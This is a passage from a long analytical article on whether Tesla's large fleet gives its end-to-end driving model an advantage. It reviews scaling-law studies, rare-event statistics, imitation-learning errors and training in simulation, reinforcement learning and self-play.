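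Tesla prefers this to written rules because driving involves many small judgments. Elluswamy's standard example is a car that crosses into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a big puddle. A programmer writing rules would have to specify how bad a puddle is compared with being on the wrong side of the road, and how far ahead the car must see before it moves over.

Each training example gives the network a huge amount of input but very little to learn from. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its input, while the output is only about two tokens. The network can therefore easily find a pattern that fits the recordings by accident. It might link braking with moving tree branches when the real reason was the turn signal on the car ahead. Varied examples help because an accidental pattern is less likely to hold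 in all of them.

Imitation also makes it important which drivers the network copies. Tesla told European regulators in a dossier that the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", but the fleet records bad drivers too, so Tesla must have some way of telling good driving from bad. Copying even excellent drivers has limits, because small errors can take the car into positions that the recorded drivers were never in.

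In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a June 2026 talk with the same title as the one in February, Elluswamy (2026) said that Tesla first released FSD in China with "literally zero China data". He showed it reversing along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. This is impressive if typical, and it suggests that the model learned something general about driving. It also weakens the idea that a company needs an enormous amount of data from everywhere, since the model coped on these roads without any recordings from China. Elluswamy gave no failure rate for China, so the clips can't show how much the missing data affected performance.

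### Testing the model in generated video

According to Elluswamy, testing is the hardest part of the work. A model can do very well in an open-loop test, where it only has to predict what the driver in a recording did, and still drive badly. In a closed-loop test, the model's own choices change what happens next, so Tesla has to run it on a real road or in a simulator.

Tesla trained a second network to be the simulator. It generates the next images for all eight cameras from the recent video and the car's steering and pedal inputs. The driving network responds to those images, the simulator generates the result, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can replay a clip in which the driver intervened and check whether a newer version does better. They can also alter a clip so that a car that stayed in its lane cuts in front of the Tesla. In one replay, an older version had driven too close to a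 person walking a dog at night, and the newer one moved further away.

That replay omitted the stop sign in the original clip. Elluswamy said this was not the important detail, which is true if the test is about the pedestrian. But a simulator that can omit a stop sign isn't yet a dependable way to test whether the car obeys them, and NHTSA is investigating how FSD handles traffic signals.

The simulator learns from the same driving data as the model it tests, so both could be wrong about a situation the fleet rarely recorded. Elluswamy responds that Tesla trains the two networks differently and gives the simulator information that the driving network doesn't get. That should catch some shared errors, though probably not all. The simulator can also train on bad driving, because it only has to learn what happens after each action.

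Tesla also trains the model in simulation, penalizing it when the simulated car hits something, so the current model no longer learns only from human examples. Once a version passes its tests, Tesla sends it to customers' cars, and engineers learn from the drivers' interventions where it still fails. Tesla also collects camera data with its own test vehicles, which it calls Fleet Validation Vehicles.

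### Four quantities that people confuse

The number of miles that customers have driven on FSD, which Tesla advertises, differs from the size of the training set, though people often treat the two as the same.

| Quantity | Latest public figure |
|---|---|
| Miles the whole fleet drives | About 500 years of driving a day, or roughly 130 million miles at 30 mph |
| Miles driven with FSD on | About 29 million a day in spring 2026, and over 15 billion in total by the end of September |
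| Clips that cars upload | None |
| Clips that Tesla trains on | One million ten-second clips in 2021, and 1.4 billion video frames in 2022 |

The frame count comes from Cadence's account of a Tesla event in 2022. At 36 frames a second, it equals roughly 11,000 hours of driving if one frame covers all the cameras, or about 1,350 hours if each camera's image counts as a frame. The 2021 training set was about 2,800 hours. The fleet now drives that much in under a minute. Today's training set is probably much larger than either, because both predate Tesla's switch to the end-to-end model.

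Musk's target of ten billion miles of "training data" is confusing once these quantities are separated. One Tesla commentator took it to mean miles that humans drove manually, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Approaching 9 Billion Miles* (2026). But the fleet covers ten billion miles in about 11 weeks, so Tesla would have passed that target long before Musk set it. If he meant miles in the training set itself, Tesla would need about 180 exabytes of video at the 2021 data rate, some 6,000 times what it had in 2022. Ten billion was a sensible next milestone only for miles driven with FSD, which totaled a little over seven billion in January, but those miles have the weakest connection to imitation learning.

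### What each kind of mile is good for

A mile driven under FSD shows how the software handles the consequences of its own decisions. The car might hesitate at a junction, annoy the driver behind and end up badly placed for the turn, a chain of mistakes that manual driving would not reveal. If the driver takes over, Tesla learns where the software failed and gets a short example of a human recovering from its error. If nobody intervenes, the mile gives some evidence that this version can handle that road, but it contains no human driving to copy. Training on such miles without filtering would mostly teach the model to do what it already does.

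Manual driving gives the model human examples to learn from. It can also cover conditions in which people prefer not to use FSD, such as heavy snow, and the data can come from any Tesla with suitable cameras, whether or not the owner pays for FSD. Owners had paid for FSD on only about 12% of the fleet in the third quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift (2025). Elluswamy said the rare events he showed at ICCV came from manual driving. But manual driving can't show whether the software would have coped, except through a comparison in shadow mode.

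Tesla therefore needs both kinds, and the total number of miles driven on FSD is better evidence of how much the software has been tested than of how much data it has learned from. Most of those miles were also driven on recent versions. By the yearly estimates in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026), customers had driven only about three billion miles on FSD by the end of 2024, so around four fifths of the current total came later.

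Tesla has never published several figures that would help outsiders judge the fleet-data argument:

- how many clips its cars upload in a day
- how many hours of driving are in the current training set
- how much of that set comes from manual driving, from FSD and from simulation
- how it decides which drivers are good enough to copy

The most useful missing figure is how much the model improves when Tesla enlarges only its training set. Tesla has presumably run that experiment many times, because it would need the result to decide how to split spending between data and computers.

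## Experiments on how driving models improve with more data

Universities and companies other than Tesla have published curves showing how their driving models improve as the training set grows. Researchers train the same kind of model on increasingly large sets of recordings and measure its errors each time. These experiments test the second premise of the fleet-data argument, that a model trained on more recordings drives better.

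### The arithmetic of a power law

In many areas of machine learning, error falls along a power law as data grows:

error = βx^c

Here x is the amount of training data, β is a positive constant, and the exponent c is negative. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law once they have fitted it to experiments.

If the data grows k-fold, the error changes by a factor of k^c. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(−1/c) times the data, which is 32 times at c = −0.2 and about 1,000 times at c = −0.1. A second halving takes the same multiple again, so two halvings need about 1,000 times the original data at c = −0.2 and about a million times at c = −0.1. More data always reduces the error on such a curve, but a company that already has a lot needs far more for a noticeable improvement.

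*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, was an early measurement of how driving models improve with more data. The researchers trained an end-to-end model on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded stretches of human driving, with the largest set totalling about 30,000 hours. They measured error as the average distance between the path the model predicted for the next six seconds and the path the driver took. Error fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error would take about 40 times the data.

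A pure power law would bring the error down to zero with enough data. No model can predict human drivers that well, because two good drivers at the same junction will brake at different moments. Researchers therefore often add a constant, a floor that the error approaches but never crosses:

error = floor + βx^c

Close to the floor, more data hardly helps, however steep the curve was at the start.

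### What a few percent costs

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found such a floor in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simple end-to-end model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, doubling the amount each time. The model received one image from a forward camera, the car's current motion, and an instruction such as to turn a certain distance ahead. It predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The main error measure was the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions at the end of that time.

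They also fitted separate curves for lane keeping, turns and lane changes. To test the curves, they fitted them to data sets of up to 2,048 hours, then compared the amount of data the curves predicted would be needed to reach a given error with the amount actually needed.

| Maneuver | Share of the data | Error after 4,096 hours | Error after 8,192 hours | Hours the curve predicted for that last error |
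|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 4,931 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 2,789 |
| Lane change | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 10,000 |
| All | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | 4,793 |

Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the overall error by only 2.6%. Using the full range of data, Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. These figures rise steeply because the error in their fit levels off at a floor. On a scale where the 16-hour model's error is 1, the floor is 0.543 and the 8,192-hour model's error is about 0.58, so even unlimited data would cut that error by only about 7%.

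Lane keeping had the largest relative improvement over the whole range, which makes sense because it makes up most of the recordings. Turning still had about twice the error of lane keeping at the end of the range. The largest set held only about 430 hours of turns, so a model can be trained on thousands of hours of driving but not much of the difficult part.

### Model size and training data

The floor in the NVIDIA experiment depended on the model, and much of the apparent shortage of data came from the model being too small. When Naumann and colleagues replaced its image network with one about twice as large, the new model needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192, or 63% less. For lane changes, it needed 78% less.

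Researchers at Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, studied this trade-off in more detail in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They left out every mile the software had driven, so their data resembles the manual driving in Tesla's fleet more than the fleet's FSD miles.

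Their models worked from a description of the scene that Waymo's other software had produced, not from camera images. The description included the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. From five seconds of this history, a model predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. It made the prediction in small steps, much as a language model predicts text one word at a time. Its training error, or loss, was higher when it had given a lower probability to what really happened.

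The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on seven budgets of computing power. A bigger model needs more computation to process each example, so on a fixed budget it trains on fewer examples. Performance suffers if a model is too small to learn enough from its examples or so big that it trains on too few. Researchers call a model of the best size, which lies in between, compute-optimal.

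As the computing budget C grew, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computing budget therefore means a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues summarize this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the dataset.

As the compute budget rose, the loss of these compute-optimal models fell roughly along a power law, but the curve bent, and a formula that included a minimum loss fitted it much better. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the curve bent because the models were nearing the limit set by the unpredictability of traffic. Limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified scene descriptions could also have caused it.

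Baniodeh and colleagues also compared their driving models with language models. At the same computing budget, the best language model has about 50 times as many parameters as the best driving model, so a driving model needs far more data for its size. They suggest this is because most driving is uneventful, with cars going straight, so a model has to process a lot of it to encounter less common situations. They also suspect that driving needs less stored knowledge than language, so a small model would be enough.

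Another Waymo team found diminishing returns on a different task, locating the objects around a car. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on camera, lidar and radar data, using up to 50 million examples from 169,000 hours of driving. More data reduced the loss at every model size, but by less and less, and the gains did not follow the clean power law seen in language models. They attribute this to the quality of the labels, most of which another network had produced, and to "the intrinsic redundancy of driving data". Tesla also relies on automatic labels and records a great deal of ordinary driving, so both problems probably affect it too.

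End-to-end models also face the problem Elluswamy described, that each example gives them very little to learn from. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to help the model learn more from each recording by training it to predict future camera images as well as the driver's actions. They did the work partly at the Chinese car-technology company Yinwang, and tested two designs on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames.

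The researchers conclude that models trained on actions alone soon level off, but their figures support this for only one of the two designs. As the training data grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames, that design's path error fell by 4% with actions alone and by 34% when it also predicted images. The other design's error fell by 22% with actions alone and by 21% with image prediction. At the largest scale, image prediction reduced collisions in both designs, by 20% and 16%, though the test had only 100 scenarios. Even the 34% reduction in error took a hundred times the data, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about −0.09.

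*DriveWAM* (2026) describes a driving model that starts from a network already trained to generate video. Its path error was still falling steadily at 100,000 clips, the largest set in the study. That set is small by industry standards, so the result doesn't conflict with the flattening that Waymo saw at 50 million examples.

### Whether the driving improves too

The errors so far come from open-loop tests. Closed-loop tests give a more mixed picture.

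The most encouraging result comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh and colleagues adapted their models to drive one car along a route and tested them in 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute increased, following a curve much like the loss curve. But the models, data and computing power all grew together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from data. The test also fails a car that is safe but much slower than the human, so it partly measures how closely the car matches the human driver.

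Naumann and colleagues got a worse result when they tested their models in NVIDIA's simulator on two stretches of highway with hardly any traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometer as the set grew another 32-fold. Making the planning part of the network larger didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

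This plateau is weak evidence about good systems, because the model was deliberately basic, had no memory of earlier frames, and left the road every kilometer. The experiment does show that open-loop error can keep falling while the driving gets no better, largely because a car that drifts off the recorded path meets situations its training didn't cover.

Zheng and colleagues tested their models by having them drive through 100 real scenes rebuilt in three dimensions. Scores for following the route and making progress rose steadily with more data. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. They attribute this to the model having to work out the rules from examples of people following them.

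Baniodeh and colleagues attribute their better result to changing only the scale, whereas most earlier studies compared different kinds of model. But Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA also kept the design fixed, and their results still plateaued. A more likely reason is that Waymo's models started from a clean description of the scene and could choose among 128 possible paths at every step, while NVIDIA's had to get everything from a single image and produced one path.

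Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside driving models to find out what improves with more data. They trained an imitation model on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes that Waymo released, and its closed-loop results leveled off after about 20,000. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from the network's internal activity where another vehicle will be one to four seconds later. If the probe succeeds, the network holds that information in some form.

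With more scenes, the models got better at ignoring distant vehicles that didn't matter but remained poor at picking out the one that did. In the simulated collisions, the imitation model's internal signal for the area around the car stayed weak until roughly the last second before impact, too late to avoid the crash. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. This suggests that they had partly learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue for where the road went. The effect shrank with more data but did not disappear.

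Jeon and colleagues then edited the network's internal prediction for another vehicle, either to put that vehicle in the car's path or to correct a mistake. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model. Better predictions can therefore sometimes improve the plan, but adding scenes hadn't produced them when they mattered most.

They also trained a model by letting it practice in simulation, where it lost points for crashing. With no more than 10,000 scenes, it collided and left the road much less often than the imitation model did with 80,000. The two models had different designs and inputs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the training method appears to have mattered more than an eightfold difference in data. The 80,000 nine-second scenes total only 200 hours of driving, so plateaus at that scale may not apply to a company with millions of hours.

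### Which recordings help most

Zheng and colleagues sorted their recordings into 23 types of situation and picked two that their model handled badly. One seems to involve changing lanes to reach a side road, and the other joining a main road from a side road. They then increased the share of those situations in a training set of 2 million recordings while keeping the set the same size.

| Situation | Recordings of it in training | Average path error |
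|---|---|---|
| Lane change toward a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 m |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 m |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 m |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 m |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 m |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 m |

For the lane change, about 17,000 well-chosen recordings, less than 1% of the set, cut the error by a third. At the overall exponent of −0.188, cutting an error by a third with unselected data would take a set about eight times as large, or around 15 million more recordings. This result is the best experimental support for Tesla's approach of searching a huge fleet for particular events. It also shows that a model may need relatively few such events. A company with a much smaller fleet could collect 17,000 examples of an awkward lane change, though perhaps not of something that happens once in 100 million miles.

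A model may not need an example of every situation, either. Zheng and colleagues removed all examples of two other situations from the training data, including steering around an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 recordings, the model handled the missing situations clearly worse than similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap nearly closed, presumably because the model could combine fast driving and steering around obstacles, which it had learned separately. This supports using large datasets, since only the models with more data could handle the missing situations this well, but it weakens the claim that a model needs recordings of every rare event.

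Two studies from 2026 also favor choosing data carefully. One of them, *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), divided recordings into groups, for example by city, and used small trials to estimate how quickly each group would stop being useful. It then repeatedly added clips from the group expected to improve the model most. The resulting model matched one trained on all the data while using 42% fewer clips. The full dataset was less than 100 hours, so nobody yet knows whether this holds at fleet scale.

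*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compares models that learn to predict what happens next in a scene. Training on a mix of two datasets from different cities lowered prediction error on unfamiliar scenes by 16.5% compared with training on the same amount of data from one of them. The evidence that diversity matters more than volume is weaker, because it depends on a single unstable training run. If variety matters this much, Tesla benefits from having customers almost everywhere. However, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used 80,000 hours of driving data from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries without a fleet the size of Tesla's.

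Waymo also tested whether a model can learn to drive from recordings of other people's cars. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the movements of surrounding road users but left out the path of the recording car. The models could still predict that car's driving reasonably well. Ten miles of such recordings were as useful for training as two to three miles of recordings that included its path.

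This reduces the need for a large fleet, because a car in traffic is surrounded by other drivers. A company could even film traffic without driving much itself. But Waymo's sensors recorded every example from a car moving through the same traffic, and measuring other vehicles' movements from ordinary video would be less accurate. Tesla's cars can also record other drivers, so the finding helps a small company catch up only if additional data has become less valuable to Tesla than to the smaller company, as a flattening curve implies.

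### From thousands of hours to billions of miles

Tesla's fleet does 500 years of driving a day, or about 180,000 hours every hour, so even the largest published experiments are small by comparison.

| Study | Largest dataset | Time the Tesla fleet needs to drive as long |
|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | About 2.4 hours |
| Li and colleagues at Waymo | 169,000 hours | 55 minutes |
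| Zheng and colleagues | About 30,000 hours | 10 minutes |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Under 3 minutes |
| Jeon and colleagues | About 200 hours | 4 seconds |

The comparison is less lopsided for data that models have actually trained on. Tesla's 2021 training set was about 2,800 hours, less than NVIDIA used. At the same data rate, the 30 petabytes of clips that Tesla had in 2022 would hold around 55,000 hours of video. Waymo's 447,000 hours were compact scene descriptions, which take up far less storage than video. Tesla's training set has surely grown since then, but the public evidence doesn't show that Tesla trains on more hours than Waymo.

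Others could also collect Waymo's amount of data without much difficulty. A hundred cars driving 12 hours a day would record about 440,000 hours in a year.

Even if all of Tesla's mileage counted, the strength of the fleet-data argument would depend on how error falls with more data, which nobody has measured at this scale. Customers' 15 billion miles on FSD are about 2,700 times the distance in Waymo's dataset. With an exponent of −0.2, training on 2,700 times the data would reduce the error to about a fifth. With −0.1, it would reduce the error to a little under half. On a curve with a floor like that of NVIDIA's smaller model, 93% of the error would remain.

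Even a fourfold extrapolation can go wrong. Naumann and colleagues fitted curves on up to 2,048 hours of driving, and these predicted that matching the 8,192-hour result would take only 4,793 hours, or 2,789 for turns. Extrapolating by a factor of thousands is a far bigger step. Predictions along other dimensions, such as model size, have worked better. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes power laws for models that generate driving video, and its prediction for a model eight times larger than any used in the fit was within 3.6% of the actual result. That is close, but in the NVIDIA experiment doubling the data changed the error by less than 3.6%.

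Using Tesla's mileage in these formulas also assumes that each new mile is as informative as the earlier ones, though a customer's 200th trip to work is mostly a repeat. It further assumes that the model and the computing budget grow with the data. With Waymo's exponents, using ten times the data efficiently would require a model about 27 times as large and nearly 190 times the computing power.

The last assumption is that prediction error measures how well a car drives on the road. If critical interventions fell in proportion to prediction error, and error scaled with data to the power of −0.2, Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement for version 15 would take 25^5, or almost 10 million, times the data, which Tesla can't have added between two versions. Serious failures could well fall faster than average error, since a small improvement may turn a near miss into an ordinary pass. The NVIDIA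 experiment gives some support for this. Between 16 and 8,192 hours of data, average error fell by about 42%, while the share of predictions that ended more than two meters off fell by about 59%. But that difference is far too small to explain a 25-fold gain, so if Tesla's claim is right, most of the gain probably came from changes to the model and its training.

### Whether data or computing is the limit

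Supporters of the fleet-data argument can point to Waymo's comparison with language models. If the best driving model needs far more data for its size than a language model does, companies should collect more data, and Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this themselves, along with better sampling. Their best models are also small, so cars could use improvements from more training data without waiting for better computers. This evidence is stronger because Waymo has little reason to promote Tesla's strategy.

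But the same study also found that the best model size grows faster than the dataset as training budgets rise, so a company that adds only data will fall further from the best balance. The larger NVIDIA model matched the smaller one with 63% less data. Li and colleagues at Waymo saw their performance curves flatten at 50 million examples, and they needed better labels and less repetitive driving as much as they needed more data.

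A company can build a very large model in its data center, but a car has to run its model many times a second on a computer of limited size and power. The 7-to-8-billion-parameter models in *DriveVLA-W0* took 118 milliseconds per decision on an H200, an NVIDIA data-center chip. Adding a small separate module to choose the action cut this to 74 milliseconds. Tesla's cameras deliver a new frame about every 28 milliseconds, and the chip in the car is much weaker than an H200.

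Companies can get around part of this limit through distillation, which Tesla used for v14 lite. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a small model can also match a larger one by proposing many possible paths, but beyond a certain point the larger model gives better results for the same computing power. Companies can also train a small model for longer than would be efficient, which uses more computing power in the data center but no more in the car.

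Computing already seems to be an important limit, judging by Tesla's cars. AI3 and AI4 cars benefit from the same fleet's recordings, but the AI3 computer can run only the reduced version of the software, and more miles won't change that. For a company with a few thousand hours of recordings, data is probably the main constraint. For one with several hundred thousand hours, as Waymo already has, the experiments suggest that a larger model, a better training method or a better choice of clips will usually help more than another year of ordinary driving.

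## Rare events, imitation errors and simulated driving

A driving model trained on thousands of hours of empty highway gains almost nothing from another hour of it, but it may gain a lot from a ten-second recording of a ladder falling off a truck. The best argument for the value of data from a fleet as large as Tesla's depends on how often its cars record such rare events.

### How often a fleet meets a rare event

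Suppose an event happens once in 10 million miles. The 15 billion miles that customers had driven on FSD by the end of September would contain about 1,500 examples, and the whole fleet would encounter it about 13 times a day. Waymo's 5.6-million-mile dataset would contain 0.56 examples on average. If such events happen independently, the chance that the dataset contains none is e^(−0.56), or 57%. In that case, Waymo would have no example to train on, however large it made its model.

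Tesla's advantage matters less for more common events. An event that happens once in 10,000 miles would appear about 560 times in Waymo's dataset and 1.5 million times in Tesla's mileage. The experiment in which Zheng and colleagues added selected recordings suggests that a small company could collect enough examples of such events.

Rare events help only if the car recognizes them. At 30 mph, a ten-second clip covers a twelfth of a mile, so only one clip in 120 million contains a one-in-10-million-mile event. If a trigger fires wrongly on one ordinary clip in a million, the fleet uploads about 1,600 false alarms a day along with 13 real examples, which staff could sort through. If it fires wrongly on one in a thousand, there are 1.6 million false alarms a day. Triggers with the lower error rate are hard to build. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities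 of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing predictors of dangerous moments tend to be overly cautious or to miss some events.

The driver's response must also be worth copying, and people often drive worst in the emergencies that a model most needs examples of. A recording of a crash shows what to avoid, but a model trained only to copy drivers can't use that information.

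### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman doubts that fixing rare problems one by one as they come up will ever make a car safe enough. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and asks how much each improves after a billion test miles.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
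| Kinds met in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those | Very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

Nobody knows which car is more like a real one. If the second is, Tesla's 15 billion FSD miles would contain about 14% of the kinds, and fixing them all would lengthen the interval to only 1.16 million miles. A year of driving by the whole fleet, about 47 billion miles, would contain 38% of the kinds, and fixing those would lengthen the interval to 1.6 million miles. This is better than any competitor could do by the same method, but it is a small improvement for 47 billion miles of driving.

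The example assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) acknowledges that engineers can generalize from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations. Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that models do this too. The more a model generalizes, the less accurately the second car in the example represents it.

A car can also get safely through a situation it wasn't trained on if it notices that something is wrong and stops or asks for help. In a later post, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of this problem, though he thinks companies need to take its effectiveness more seriously. Remote assistance would make a driverless service depend less on the size of its training set.

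### Why ordinary driving drowns out the rest

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain mathematically why adding ordinary miles is such an inefficient way to learn about dangerous ones. During training, software estimates how to adjust the network from the average over a batch of examples. Suppose that only dangerous examples carry useful information and that ordinary ones contribute only random noise. Liu and Feng define the rarity r of the dangerous examples as

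r = −log₁₀(share of examples that are dangerous)

Under these assumptions, an estimate that uses all the examples has at least 10^r times the variance of one that keeps only the contributions of the dangerous examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger, so the trainer would need about a million times as many examples to get an equally precise estimate.

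The assumptions hold best at the start of training, and ordinary driving does teach a model some things, such as how to stay in a lane. But the result explains why discarding almost all the data makes sense for reasons beyond saving storage. It also explains why progress gets harder, since a safer car produces fewer dangerous examples to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, common methods for rebalancing data can handle about a thousand ordinary examples per rare one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million.

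Defining "dangerous" is difficult too. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that a model needs near misses as well as crashes. Even a crash recording may show ordinary driving until its last few seconds.

Liu and Feng list Tesla's shadow mode among the ways to find more rare events, though they note that no details have been published. They also suggest improving how well models generalize, since people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. That figure somewhat understates human learning, because a learner driver has already spent about sixteen years learning what objects are and how other people behave.

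Companies may also be able to estimate rare driving behavior from common behavior. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one formula with one or two parameters fits both everyday variation in driving and rare, dangerous deviations, in data from several countries. If that holds up, a company could fit the formula to a modest dataset and simulate rare swerves at a realistic rate. The formula covers only how vehicles move, so it wouldn't help with unusual objects such as a ladder on the road.

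### How small errors compound

Imitation has another weakness that more recordings of good driving don't remove. People rarely drift toward the edge of the road, so a model that copies them is trained on few examples of steering back. If a small steering error takes the car there, the model's next decision is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the model makes a mistake in a fraction ε of its decisions on familiar ground, and that after the first mistake every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at the first of T decisions spoils all T of them, one at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore about

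ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected error of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the drive. In that case, a system that makes ten decisions a second, with one mistake in 10,000, would make on average about 18 wrong decisions in a one-minute drive and 72 in a two-minute drive. If errors never compounded, it would make 0.06 in the one-minute drive.

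This is a worst case. A real car that is a few inches off center is usually still in a situation the training data covers, and some recordings show drivers correcting themselves. More data also reduces ε, but only slowly if error falls as it did in the scaling experiments.

A year later Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The model drives, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the model trains on those labels as well. Because the training set includes the model's own mistakes, error can be limited to growing in proportion to the length of the drive, as long as the expert can recover from those mistakes.

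Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, compared plain imitation with training on corrections in a simulator, using models that drive from camera views. Plain imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps of experience, while models trained on corrections kept getting better. They then adapted the models to real images and tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, where plain imitation scored 18.6 and a model of the same design trained on corrections scored 30.1.

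### Copying the wrong cue

A model can also copy the right action for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave a well-known example in 2019, in which a model's camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the model learns to brake when the light is on and pays little attention to pedestrians. It does very well in open-loop tests. But when the model itself drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the car doesn't stop.

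Another billion miles wouldn't help, because the light and the braking would occur together in all of them. Extra data helps if it includes cases where they don't, as when a driver takes over from the model and brakes while the light is still off.

A car's own motion is a more realistic example than a dashboard light. A car that has stood still for ten seconds will probably stay still for the next tenth of a second, whatever the traffic light shows. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past motion from their NVIDIA models to make the models learn from the images. Jeon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can do well on standard benchmarks using only the state of its own car.

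### What interventions add

Recordings of drivers taking over from FSD are close to the data DAgger needs. Ordinary manual driving and footage of other people's cars can't supply them. At 29 million FSD miles a day and Tesla's own figure of 25,000 miles between interventions, Tesla's customers would provide about 1,200 of these recordings a day. A company with 1,000 supervised test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would get eight a day if its software had the same intervention rate.

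Driver interventions are a rough substitute for an expert's labels, though. The expert in DAgger labels every moment, while a driver gives no correction until taking over, which may be seconds after the first mistake. If the driver doesn't notice the mistake, there is no correction. Interventions also become rarer as the software improves, and a customer's hurried swerve isn't always worth copying. Even so, interventions are a stronger argument for Tesla's strategy than the total mileage.

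### Adding rewards to imitation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and giving it points for good results, so it can learn from a crash as well as from good driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Waymo model trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The model lost points in simulation for coming within about a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. It learned other behavior, such as how people normally drive at junctions, through imitation.

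They also trained a classifier to predict the scenes in which Waymo's existing planner would have a collision or near miss, and used it to pick out the hardest scenes. The table shows in what share of the hardest 1% of test scenes the car collided or left the road.

| Training clips | Imitation alone | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 million, unselected | 9.7% | 3.7% |
| 400,000, the hardest 10% of a separate set | 5.8% | 2.6% |
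| 40,000, the hardest 1% of that set | 7.7% | 3.6% |

The combined method trained on 40,000 hard clips failed less than half as often as imitation trained on 6.4 million ordinary ones. When both methods used the hardest 10% of clips, it failed 38% less often than a stronger imitation method that trained in simulation. Hard clips also improved imitation, which supports Tesla's search for rare events, but 40,000 clips total only about 110 hours.

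The combined method's gains came from the difficult scenes. On the full mix of test scenes, it did no better than the stronger imitation method (a failure rate of 2.8% against 2.5%), and it covered only 88% of the human driver's distance. Some of its failures were artifacts of the simulation, in which other road users replayed their recorded movements and didn't react. In 15 of the 40 failures classified for this method, another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the original driver had been.

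### Self-play without human drivers

Self-play gets around this by filling the simulated road with copies of the model. *TerraZero* (2026), another self-play project, describes the main advantage, which is that the traffic improves along with the model and the interactions become harder without anybody designing them.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a model this way in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using 1.6 billion kilometers (about a billion miles) of simulated driving and no recordings of human drivers. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same small network. The researchers gave each road user different priorities, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights, and none had access to the others' priorities.

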